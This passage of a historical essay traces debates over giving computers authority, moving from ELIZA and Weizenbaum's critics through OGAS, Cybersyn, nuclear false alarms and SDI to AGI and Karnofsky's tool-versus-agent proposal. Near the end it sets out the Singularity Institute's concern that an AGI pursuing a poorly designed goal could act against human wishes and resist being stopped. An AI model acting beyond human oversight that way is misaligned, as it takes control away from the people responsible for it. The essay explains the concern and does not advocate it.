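The reply is "How long have you been tired of people shouting at you". The meaning of the words after "I am" does not affect the reply, so the same rules would turn "I am seventeen" into "How long have you been seventeen".

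Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", and the program responds "Who in particular are you thinking of", because people who say "everybody" often have someone specific in mind. If the program finds no keyword, it makes a neutral remark or returns to something the user said earlier. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman says that her boyfriend made her come there, and later types only "Bullies". The program responds by asking whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The connection looks shrewd, but the program probably returned to her earlier remark only because it found no keyword in "Bullies".

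ELIZA kept its rules in a separate script that anyone could replace. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who drew patients out by reflecting their words back to them. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of ELIZA and its maker, quotes him as saying he chose this because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. Answering every question with another question seems attentive in a therapist, though it would make a bank clerk seem broken or rude.

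### The users and the psychiatrists

Weizenbaum had hoped that explaining the program would destroy the illusion, and wrote in 1966 that once people understand how such a program works, "its magic crumbles away". But his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few remarks with it. He was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved, and later wrote that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

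The psychiatrists shocked him more. In 1966 Kenneth Colby, James Watt and John Gilbert proposed a computer system that could treat several hundred patients an hour. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (D'Amato, 1977), an article by a law professor at Northwestern University, quotes their assurance that the system would not replace the therapist. He would help to design and operate it, and would be much more efficient because he would no longer see patients one at a time. But at 300 patients an hour, he would have 12 seconds for each, so he could hardly supervise the treatment itself. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought no existing program was good enough for psychiatric use, but added that the same was true of some human therapists. He looked forward to sessions with a computer for a few dollars each.

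### Computer Power and Human Reason

Weizenbaum answered the enthusiasts in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" that a computer could in principle attain. But he argued that intelligence develops through experience, and that a computer's experience would differ from a person's because it has no human body or childhood. It cannot know, for example, what it is like to touch another person's hand. He concluded that its intelligence, however great, would always be alien to some human affairs.

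He also distinguished calculating, which applies rules to reach a result, from choosing, which depends on a person's judgement about what matters. He quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had written that the officials behind the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated". In a 1972 article he had already argued that if nobody is responsible for a machine's output, people who disagree with it have no basis for challenging it.

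Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of judging and psychotherapy for two reasons. The first was that, since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This reason would no longer apply if somebody found a way. The second was that even when computers made the right decision, they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", an objection that would hold however well they performed.

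The second reason needs an explanation of what can be wrong with a correct decision. Suppose a judge gives a father custody after hearing what the child is afraid of, while a program gives him custody because he lives in a district where fathers have usually done well. The child ends up in the same home, but the mother can dispute the judge's reason, while the program's reason has nothing to do with her as a parent. This is a good argument for requiring reasons that the losing side can recognise as relevant. It excludes machines permanently only if no machine could ever have such reasons, which Weizenbaum supported with his claim that machines would remain alien.

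### McCarthy's question about a cure

John McCarthy circulated a hostile review in draft. Weizenbaum (1976) replied on 16 April in *A Response to John McCarthy*, accepting that nobody should program a computer to do something that no one should do at all. The two men also agreed that psychotherapy was sometimes worth doing, so McCarthy saw no objection to a machine that did it, provided it cured people.

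Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders but harms the patient and perhaps the surgeon. He accepted that surgeons have to see a patient as an object while operating, but he thought they should still remember the whole person. He also thought nobody should encourage patients to see themselves as objects, and he feared that therapy by computer would necessarily encourage this.

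McCarthy answered two days later with *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He proposed a public debate on whether it was immoral to try to make a program that treats psychiatric patients, "assuming the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side-effects". On this view, damage to patients' picture of themselves is a side effect that researchers can look for, and a program that relieved depression but left people thinking of themselves as faulty machines would fail the test.

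This answers the worry about the patients, but Weizenbaum also feared for everyone else. He believed that machine therapy would spread an image of what it means to be human that would do too much harm to the whole culture. An ordinary trial could not detect this, because it compares treated patients with untreated ones, and a change in the whole society's outlook would affect both groups. Researchers might learn something by comparing places that adopted the machines at different times. Weizenbaum used the strong word "necessarily" but offered no evidence that the change would happen. Still, a better program would not remove the worry and might increase it, because more people would use the program.

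McCarthy also denied that different experience must prevent a computer from understanding people. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that understanding can survive the loss of much sensory information, but not that it needs no body, because deaf and blind people still feel pain, hunger and touch, and other people bring them up. *Reply to Weizenbaum* (McCarthy, 1986) later gave a better argument. People know more about viruses, dogs and apes than any of these know about themselves, so a program might learn about people by experiment and come to know more about them than they know about themselves. Such a program could be a good diagnostician without having any sympathy for its patients.

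In 1976, McCarthy and Weizenbaum were closer on practical policy than their tone suggests. McCarthy thought that work on a computer therapist was premature until scientists understood mental processes better, and there was no candidate he would support. He opposed calling the research obscene because he thought people who heard this would start asking how to prevent it. He asked how a graduate student in AI could be sure of not committing an obscenity. Weizenbaum asked scientists to refuse such work but did not propose a law. However, his main objection would remain even if the science improved enough to remove McCarthy's reason for waiting.

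### Three other readers

Benjamin Kuipers, of MIT's AI laboratory, thought the harsh accusations in Weizenbaum's book hid some important concerns. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) restated these concerns more calmly. He argued that psychiatrists and judges need to share a good deal of culture with the people they deal with, and that an enormous cultural gulf would separate even an intelligent computer from people. He therefore considered computers unsuitable for these jobs on technical, not moral, grounds.

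Kuipers's version of the objection is easier to test and refute than Weizenbaum's, because it would no longer apply if a machine learned enough of the culture to do the job. The objection would also apply to a human judge who knew nothing of the defendant's way of life. Kuipers made a separate point about responsibility that better performance would not affect. He wrote that until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, a human being must be responsible for anything a machine does.

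Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on DENDRAL and MYCIN, reduced the book to a short argument in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore experience that language cannot describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy.

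Buchanan challenged the first premise by arguing that people sometimes want anonymity, as when they vote. The second premise is weak for a different reason, which is that no judge or therapist fully understands another person either. The relevant question is how much understanding a particular task needs, and a machine's results on that task are evidence about that.

Buchanan disliked Weizenbaum's hostility to giving reasons. In the book, Weizenbaum had asked why anyone should have to explain the duty not to treat life as an object. Buchanan replied that the public and its representatives could not make informed decisions if scientists kept their reasons to themselves. He preferred Wiener's rule of giving people and computers the work that belongs to each. He wanted programs to show their reasoning and their limits, so that a manager could override them and accept responsibility for the result.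 This would replace Weizenbaum's limits on where computers could be used with limits on their authority.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg found one persuasive argument in the book. In the text he sent McCarthy in March, Lederberg (1976) agreed that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of being human, and of "having shared love". He added that people should demand the same of the human beings they trust for moral leadership. In a later version, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he turned to therapy and asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether some found it useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that such conversations helped.

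The first question is a good one, because the secretary knew she was typing to a program. OpenAI's head of safety also knew that ChatGPT was a program, yet compared an emotional conversation with it to therapy, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*. Evidently, people confide in a machine even when they know what it is. Lederberg compared its possible value to reading a book. He was sceptical but did not think his scepticism settled the matter.

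### D'Amato's computer judge

D'Amato mainly complained that Weizenbaum ignored costs. Most people could not afford a therapist, so their real choice was between a computer and nothing. He also cited studies in which patients of therapists did no better than similar people who had no treatment, which weakens the case both for insisting on human therapists and for imitating them. D'Amato proposed comparing people who used a computer, people who saw a therapist and people who had neither. He did not fully support computer therapy because a program might encourage something terrible that its makers had not foreseen. If they had not programmed it to treat botulism as deadly, for example, it might approve of a patient's plan to put the germs in a city's water.

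He then asked what society would gain and lose if computers replaced judges. For the sake of argument, he assumed that existing law determined an answer to every case. A jury would still establish the facts. The computer would compare them with the facts of earlier cases and print a number, positive if the plaintiff should win and negative if the defendant should. A number near zero would mean a close case.

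D'Amato's method was multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit past results. He wanted to start with procedural questions, such as which state's law applies to an accident. Suppose that courts have decided 16 such cases, four for each combination of two facts:

| Both parties live in the home state | The injury involved a local traffic rule | Courts applied home-state law | Score |
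|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 1 of 4 | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0 of 4 | −1.0 |

If *a* and *b* stand for the two facts, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, the best-fitting formula is

score = 0.75*a* − 0.25*b*

A positive score means home-state law applies. In the second row, where one court in four had disagreed with the others, the computer would apply home-state law every time.

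D'Amato expected this to save a great deal of money. Litigants with weak cases often argue about procedure to wear the other side down, and he thought most people would prefer a cheap, prompt answer to a perfect one. He also expected impartiality, because a computer has no bias unless somebody programs one into it. But the formula comes from judges' past decisions. If those judges had unfairly favoured local residents, the weight of 0.75 would include their bias, even though nobody had deliberately programmed it in.

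D'Amato acknowledged that his system would freeze the law. As a safeguard, he suggested that a higher court could review cases with scores between −0.05 and 0.05. This would have missed his own example, a 1965 case in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin about a car accident in Nebraska. Everyone involved, including the insurer, came from Wisconsin, but a long line of precedents required Nebraska law, which would probably have prevented the injured passenger from recovering anything. The court overruled those precedents. A computer that relied on them would have given the case a score close to −1, far outside the range for review. The safeguard may therefore miss the cases that most need a new rule, because they look the most settled. D'Amato replied that the legislature could change the law, and he was not sure that the Wisconsin court had been right.

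In *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, Smith (1998), a Canadian law professor who directed research on AI and law, rejected the question itself. He argued that it assumes that law is clear, stable and governed by rules, and that it repeats what he called Descartes' error, the belief that intelligence can exist without a human body. He cited patients with damage to the emotional part of the brain who could choose the best plan but could not act on it.

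D'Amato had openly assumed that the law was determinate, so the first objection mainly shows how much his thought experiment differed from a real court. The second objection hardly applies to his proposal, because his computer only had to print a number. Both objections are claims about what machines can do. Smith supported them by noting that no computer of his day could handle language as well as a two-year-old, but today's computers can.

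Other replies would hold even if machines judged as well as people. In Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), the law professor Ryan Calo observed that an algorithm could have produced the Supreme Court decisions that upheld slavery and the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, but would not have known decades later that it had been wrong. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, thought people would still have a place even if computers wrote better opinions, because somebody has to develop the law. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* makes the more basic objection that a machine's decisions differ in kind from a person's even when they are no worse. Somebody harmed by a moral agent, such as a person, can say the agent wronged them. This gives defendants a reason to want a human judge, though perhaps not one who makes many more mistakes.

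### Moor and the choice of values

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, wanted to settle as much of this debate as possible by evidence. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he argued that nobody yet knew whether computers would match people at most kinds of decision, and that testing them was the way to find out. A record of results is enough when the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but when they are unclear, as in grading essays, people also have to examine the reasons given for each decision, which MYCIN showed a program could supply.

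Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat infections better than anyone in the community, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at treating them. The argument is weaker for a judge who has to decide whether a remark was a threat or a joke, though an informed outsider might learn to do that too. Examining a computer's reasons is also difficult because, as ELIZA had shown, people readily see understanding in fluent text produced without any.

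Moor then considered three general limits and found a counterexample to each:

| Computers should never make decisions that... | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|
| people want to make | Medical decisions, if a computer would save many more lives |
| people make more competently | Boring or dangerous work, such as long space flights |
| people cannot override | Driving, if accidents soar whenever people take over |

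The last example challenges both Buchanan's authority limit and the handle Wiener wanted in his automatic car. If overriding the machine usually makes things worse, more people will die when overriding is allowed. Whether overriding usually makes things worse is also a question for evidence, and the answer may differ between a car and a court.

Moor accepted only one limit, that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. Better performance cannot justify lifting this limit, because nobody can say that a machine performs better without first deciding what counts as better. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replied that values are intertwined with computers' decisions and cannot be separated from them.

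A psychiatric example supports her. Suppose a program advises whether to admit a patient who may be suicidal, and let *p* be the probability of serious harm if the patient goes home. If failing to admit someone in danger is *L* times as bad as admitting someone needlessly, the program should recommend admission when

*p* > 1/(1 + *L*)

With *L* = 4, the program recommends admission above a risk of 20 per cent, and with *L* = 9, above 10 per cent. Choosing *L* means weighing safety against liberty, and people can do this openly, as Moor would want. But if the program learns from a hospital's past admissions, it will reproduce whatever balance the staff happened to strike, and people may not notice that there was a choice. Johnson's objection is better evidence that Moor's limit would take a lot of work to enforce than that people should abandon it.

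Moor wrote that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is and why it is better to use one, and that economic incentives could easily lead them to stop asking. D'Amato's case for cheap therapy faces the same problem. A clinic might install a program for patients who would otherwise see nobody, and then find that it no longer needed to pay therapists for its other patients.

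## Computers for economic planning and missile defence, 1962 to 1985

While Weizenbaum and McCarthy argued about machines that might treat patients, several governments were trying to use computers to run factories and watch for nuclear missiles. These projects came closer than any earlier ones to the governing machine that Dubarle had imagined in 1948, although their software was narrow. It balanced quantities of goods, flagged unusual figures or tracked objects in the sky. People argued mostly about what should happen after the computer produced an answer.

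### OGAS

Soviet planners set production targets for the whole country and had to make the targets fit together. Suppose that making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel. If everyone else needs 90 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, total output of steel (*s*) and coal (*c*) must satisfy

*s* = 90 + 0.1*c*

*c* = 50 + 0.5*s*

The answer is 100 tonnes of each. But the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of products, so 10,000 products have 100 million possible links. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who became director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev in 1962, warned that without new methods, planning would need the entire Soviet adult population by 1980.

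Glushkov's remedy was a national computer network known by its Russian initials, OGAS. The historian Benjamin Peters, quoted in P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, calls it the most ambitious attempt to network the Soviet Union. Glushkov wanted some 20,000 computer centres in factories and other enterprises, about 200 larger ones in cities, and one in Moscow. The network would collect production and supply figures at their source, work out plans from them, and revise the plans as conditions changed. He had also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments, but dropped the idea on the advice of the head of the Academy of Sciences.

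Glushkov estimated that the network would cost about 20 billion roubles over 15 years and promised that it would earn back several times as much. He told the leadership that building it would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined.

The ministries also had reason to dislike the network because it would draw its figures directly from the shop floor, threatening their control over what Moscow knew and the reserves that managers built up by overstating their needs. Soviet managers did this routinely, because they could lose their bonuses if they missed a target. If the steelworks in the example claims to need 0.6 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel, the plan gives it about 61 tonnes, when it needs only about 51.

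The plan reached the Politburo in October 1970 with promised backing from Leonid Brezhnev and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, according to New East Digital Archive. Neither man attended the meeting. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the network and reportedly praised a more modest use of computers at a poultry farm, where they switched lights and music on and off to make hens lay. He also did not want the rival Central Statistical Administration to control the system. The Politburo refused to fund the national network but let ministries build their own computer systems, so they got better records without having to share them.

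OGAS therefore never tested whether computers could plan an economy. But even a program that left the politicians to choose the 90 tonnes and the 50 would have shifted power, because it would have changed who could see the figures behind the plan.

### How Cybersyn worked

Chile's project was far smaller, and the government built part of it. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in November 1970. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other companies, often because workers had already seized the factories. Medina (2013), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, notes that fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's list. The government appointed managers to the firms by party quota, and some were unqualified.

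Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at Corfo, the state development agency, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. Beer had applied cybernetics to the steel industry after reading Wiener's book in 1950. He believed that any stable organisation had five levels of control, like the human nervous system, and he explained them to Allende in November 1971. Allende insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer reached the top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

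The project, called Cybersyn, had access to one mainframe computer. The team connected it to the factories with telex machines, which send typed messages over a line. Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn* that the state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage, bought by the previous government and never installed. Factories sent figures daily. Engineers chose about five indicators for each plant, such as its output or use of raw materials. They also tracked the share of workers absent as a measure of "social unease".

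A program called Cyberstride then looked for changes that mattered. Suppose a factory usually makes about 100 units a day, give or take 10, and one day makes 80. The low figure could mean a single bad day, a lasting drop or the start of a decline, for which the best forecasts for the next day are 100, 80 and 60 respectively. If the three are considered equally likely at first and the factory then makes 84, Bayes' rule gives a lasting drop a probability of 73 per cent, a single bad day 22 per cent and a decline about 4 per cent. Cyberstride used a more elaborate version of this method. It discarded ordinary variation so that officials would not have to read every figure from every plant.

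Under Beer's rule, a warning would go first to the manager of the enterprise, who would have a fixed time to deal with the problem in any way he liked. If he failed, the warning would pass to the Corfo committee for his industry, then to Corfo's general management, and finally to its most senior officials, who would meet in an operations room with seven chairs and a set of screens. The engineers set the time limit for each plant. Beer called this "designing freedom", because a longer limit gave a factory more independence.

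### The strike and the argument over control

In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike intended to bring the economy to a halt. Flores set up an emergency centre with 20 telex machines running at once, and the network carried about 2,000 messages a day on blocked roads, fuel and available trucks. In Medina (2014), *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, the Spanish version of the earlier article, a Corfo official recalls that the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 truckers were on strike. The government survived the strike, and Allende made Flores economics minister.

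Cosma Shalizi (2022), in notes also titled *Project Cybersyn*, points out that the government seems to have used neither Cyberstride nor the operations room to deal with the strike, though the strike is often described as Cybersyn's triumph. Telegrams would have worked as well as the telex network. The network probably gave the government more time and a better bargaining position, but the strike ended with a political deal that brought generals into the cabinet.

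Cyberstride had delays of more than 48 hours on the first computer. The team moved it to a less busy one, but Shalizi concludes that results still came back too late to catch problems early. The operations room's screens showed slides that graphic designers had drawn by hand. But the telex network gave the government a daily report on the economy that was only a few days old, whereas earlier statistics had taken six months.

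Beer maintained that the system decentralised decisions. He wanted workers to help model their own factories, because nobody knew a plant better than the people who worked in it. He gave the operations room large buttons so that workers' committees could use it without typing. In a February 1973 lecture he said he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power". The Chilean weekly *Ercilla* called the project "Mr Beer's Big Brother", and another magazine said the government was controlling people by computer. The British magazines *New Scientist* and *Science for People* also accused it of centralising power.

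The critics were closer to the truth about what Chile built. Engineers often ignored the workers and dealt with management. One who modelled textile factories told Beer that he had not met a single manager really motivated by the central idea, and that managers accepted the work only as a tool for managing in the old way. The rule on warnings failed too, which mattered because managers have much less freedom to solve a problem their own way once their superiors know about it. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled sending results to Corfo without notifying the factory managers. According to Shalizi, who quotes Medina's book on the project, staff sometimes alerted the enterprise, Corfo's telex room and the project's director at the same time.

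But the comparison to Big Brother overstates what the system could do, since it had only about five figures per factory and no authority of its own. At one electrical firm, workers used the published figures to argue for bonuses. The same program could have supported either Beer's arrangement or what his critics feared, depending on who got its warnings first. Beer himself wrote that his tools could become "instruments of oppression" if an old system of government adopted them piecemeal. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa both invited him to build similar systems. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before anyone could try the full design.

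### False alarms

A Chilean manager could have days to deal with a warning, but American officers watching for a nuclear attack had minutes. A missile from the Soviet Union would arrive in about half an hour, and one from a submarine might arrive in ten minutes.

On 9 November 1979 the computers of the North American air defence command in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack because data for simulating one had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president on board. Officers confirmed that satellites and radar stations had detected nothing, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

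On 3 June 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the numbers changed without a sensible pattern and did not match those at other command posts, and the sensors again showed nothing. A faulty 46-cent chip was putting 2s into routine messages that should have reported 000 missiles. The fault recurred three days later.

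In both years the authority limit worked. The computers could raise an alarm, but people decided what it meant and could check it against a separate source of information. The early responses were also reversible, since a bomber crew can switch its engines off again. But a human check may get weaker with use. An officer who had dismissed every alarm of a Soviet attack would have been right every time, but would have been wrong if a real attack had come.

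### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called Strategic Computing and planned to spend about $600 million on AI and faster computers in its first five years. The programme had three demonstration projects: a vehicle that would find its own way across country, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The last two would leave decisions to people. But DARPA also wrote in the plan that, in future defence against nuclear missiles, the need for speed would probably force people to rely almost completely on automated systems.

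This prospect alarmed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that had started in 1981 among researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. In its 1984 assessment of the programme, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations, and that nobody should therefore use them for decisions that could have devastating consequences.

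People also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so this argument needs some reason to think they would do better than a program. The false alarms provide one. Nobody had foreseen that a test attack would appear on the live screens, but the officers could still ask whether the screens made sense and compare them with the sensors. A program could make the same comparison only if its designers had thought to include it.

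### Parnas's objections

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars, was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles using weapons and sensors in space and on the ground. Its software would have to detect an attack, calculate the missiles' paths, distinguish warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets, and check which targets had been destroyed.

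David Parnas, a leading software engineer, joined the SDI panel on computing for this "battle management" and resigned on 28 June 1985. He did not oppose military work. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop software for the A-7 fighter-bomber and remained a consultant to the Navy. His resignation came with eight short essays, published as Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

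Parnas began by contrasting software with a bridge. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. In software, changing one digit may completely change what the program does. A program with 10 yes-or-no variables has up to 1,024 states, few enough to test one by one, but a program with 300 may have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programmers therefore make software reliable by trial and error. They release it once they find new mistakes slowly enough, and correct the rest while people use it.

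Parnas argued that SDI could not go through this process. First, nobody knew exactly what the software had to do. Programmers choose how to recognise a target based on its characteristics, but the Soviet Union controlled those characteristics and could change them on the day of battle. It could also destroy some of the computers and jam the links between them, so the programmers could not know what equipment would be working.

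Second, nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Even small changes to military aircraft software required flight tests under near-battle conditions, and mistakes still appeared in combat. A realistic test of SDI would need thousands of missiles and decoys, launched by an opponent who was trying to defeat it.

Third, nobody could repair the SDI software while it was in use. Parnas described programmers flying out to ships by helicopter, and trucks in Vietnam with debugging notes on the walls around their computers. The war SDI was meant for would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs.

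Parnas did not expect AI to help with missile defence. He thought rule-based programs were even harder to trust than ordinary ones, because their makers added a new rule whenever the old ones failed, until nobody could predict what the program would do. He had read that R1, a successful program for configuring computer orders, had become a maintenance nightmare. Expert systems also depended on human expertise, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. Wiener had made a similar objection to training machines for atomic war.

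He also did not expect mathematical proof to help. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which SDI did not have. Researchers have since proved much longer programs correct. In 2009 an Australian team published a proof for an operating system core of about 8,700 lines. But the team knew precisely what that program was supposed to do, and better methods of proof would not have told anyone how a Soviet decoy would behave.

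### The defenders' replies

*Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft reply in John McCarthy's files, argues that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. *Statement on SDI* (1985), from the same files, rejects the opponents' claim that reliable programs were impossible, though it admits that the space programme had suffered system failures. Parnas had not proved anything impossible, but he had argued that nobody could have good grounds for trusting the system. Even a perfect program would not have let the United States give up its missiles if nobody had reason to trust it. The space programme was also an easier case, because NASA could rehearse its missions and correct many problems during a flight.

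In the panel's report at the end of 1985, the other members agreed that a single, tightly coordinated system would be too complex. They proposed many battle stations that would work largely on their own. Engineers could then test one station or a small group and estimate how the whole system would perform, and losing a few stations would not disable the rest.

CPSR helped organise a public debate on the question at MIT that October. Charles Seitz, a computer scientist on the panel, and Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, argued for this design. Parnas and Weizenbaum took the other side. In 1987, CPSR gave Parnas its first Norbert Wiener Award. Bowyer (2002) built teaching material on the ethics of safety-critical software around the presentations by Parnas and Seitz.

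The panel's design would make the software simpler, but the estimate depends on the stations failing independently. Suppose 10,000 warheads have to pass three layers of defence, each of which would stop 90 per cent of them on its own. If the failures are independent, 10 warheads get through. If all three layers use the same mistaken assumption about decoys and miss the same tenth of the warheads, 1,000 get through. Parnas had already listed independent failures among the conditions that had let software cope with broken parts, and he thought SDI would meet none of them.

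Defenders also said the shield need not be perfect, since even one that let some warheads through would make a Soviet general unsure that an attack would succeed. That is a reasonable argument for some missile defence, but such a shield would not achieve Reagan's aim, because a country that expects 1,000 warheads to get through still needs to deter their launch.

### When there is no time to decide

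SDI's planners hoped to hit missiles while their engines were still burning, before they released their warheads and decoys. This phase lasted perhaps 300 seconds. If detection took 60 seconds and the weapons needed 120 to destroy the missiles, someone would have two minutes to decide whether to fire. A person approving each shot at 1,000 missiles would have about an eighth of a second per missile.

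At a Senate hearing in April 1984, officials acknowledged that a computer might therefore have to make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president, and Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, said he certainly hadn't. Senator Joseph Biden worried that a mistake might provoke a Soviet attack. Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, suggested that technology might prevent the president from making a mistake.

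Firing at missiles that are not there is much less dangerous than launching a nuclear strike, and this is the best argument for giving a defensive system authority that nobody should give an offensive one. But the Soviet Union might not have seen weapons fired in space as defensive, especially if they hit one of its satellites or a rocket on an ordinary launch.

Limiting a machine's authority takes more than a rule that a person decides. Chile had such a rule and enough time to follow it, but the staff in Santiago could bypass it by telling a manager's superiors immediately. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 had only minutes, but they could check sensors and were free to wait. With SDI, the president could have kept authority only by deciding in advance when the system was allowed to fire, which would have meant trusting it to recognise an attack nobody had ever seen.

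## Tools or agents: the argument from 1997 to 2019

The quarrel over missile defence was about how much authority to give a narrow system. No general-purpose system existed, and most AI researchers had stopped trying to build one. After the expert systems, they mainly wrote programs for particular jobs, which Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the field's early leaders, called "performance programs" in *Eye on the Prize* (1995). He thought AI was about to return to its original aim of general, humanlike competence, and he expected the new general programs to use specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

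### A name and a test

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. He argued that such systems and molecular manufacturing would change warfare far more than the Pentagon expected.

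The term spread through other people, who had not seen the paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI around 2002. He thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel preferred it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "strong AI", partly because that term implied that systems such as Deep Blue were "weak", although Deep Blue played chess well. He admitted that no real system would be completely general. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term became popular among computer scientists who were frustrated with the direction of their field.

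In 2005 Nilsson proposed a way to measure progress towards the general aim. His "employment test", which the Foresight Institute quotes, requires AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress is the fraction of these jobs that they can do. His lecture slides included jobs such as receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. He later specified that a job counted if machines were able to do it, even if no employer had automated it.

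Nilsson's test measures automation better than generality. If the list has 1,000 jobs, one machine that can do 600 of them scores 60 per cent, and so do 600 machines that can do one each. Nilsson wanted general systems that people could teach, but his score would not show whether anyone had built one. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) illustrates the difficulty with a scientist in the 1960s who might have taken a self-driving car as proof of general intelligence. Google got its car to drive partly by mapping the roads in great detail beforehand, which helped the car only with driving.

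More recent tests measure abilities instead of performance in jobs. Fortune (2026) describes a 2025 test by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others that divides intelligence into ten cognitive domains. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on it. Such a test can reveal a gap, in memory for example, that a list of jobs would not show, though an employer would still have to find out whether the gap mattered.

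### Karnofsky's proposal

Some people who expected AGI feared it. The Singularity Institute, a small American charity that later became MIRI, believed that an AGI would act to maximise a utility function, a numerical score for how good each possible outcome is. It believed that unless somebody designed this function with great care, the machine would pursue something people did not want, and nobody would be able to stop it. The institute wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" AGI, whose function would be compatible with human wishes.

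Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the institute to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance that a Friendly design would lead to disaster above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer design that people already used every day.

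Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. As Karnofsky described it, the program first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, based on the data it has, and then reports the calculation, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so they could build even an AGI that stopped after reporting.

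Suppose a woman is driving to an airport at a quarter to nine in the morning, and a program finds three routes. The motorway takes 30 minutes, the coast road takes 38, and back streets past a primary school take 27. The program counts only minutes, so it recommends the back streets. She remembers the children and takes the motorway. Her decision takes a little attention and adds three minutes to the drive, but it corrects a flaw in the tool's objective before the flaw does any harm, whereas the owner of Wiener's bottle factory discovered a similar flaw only once he was bankrupt.

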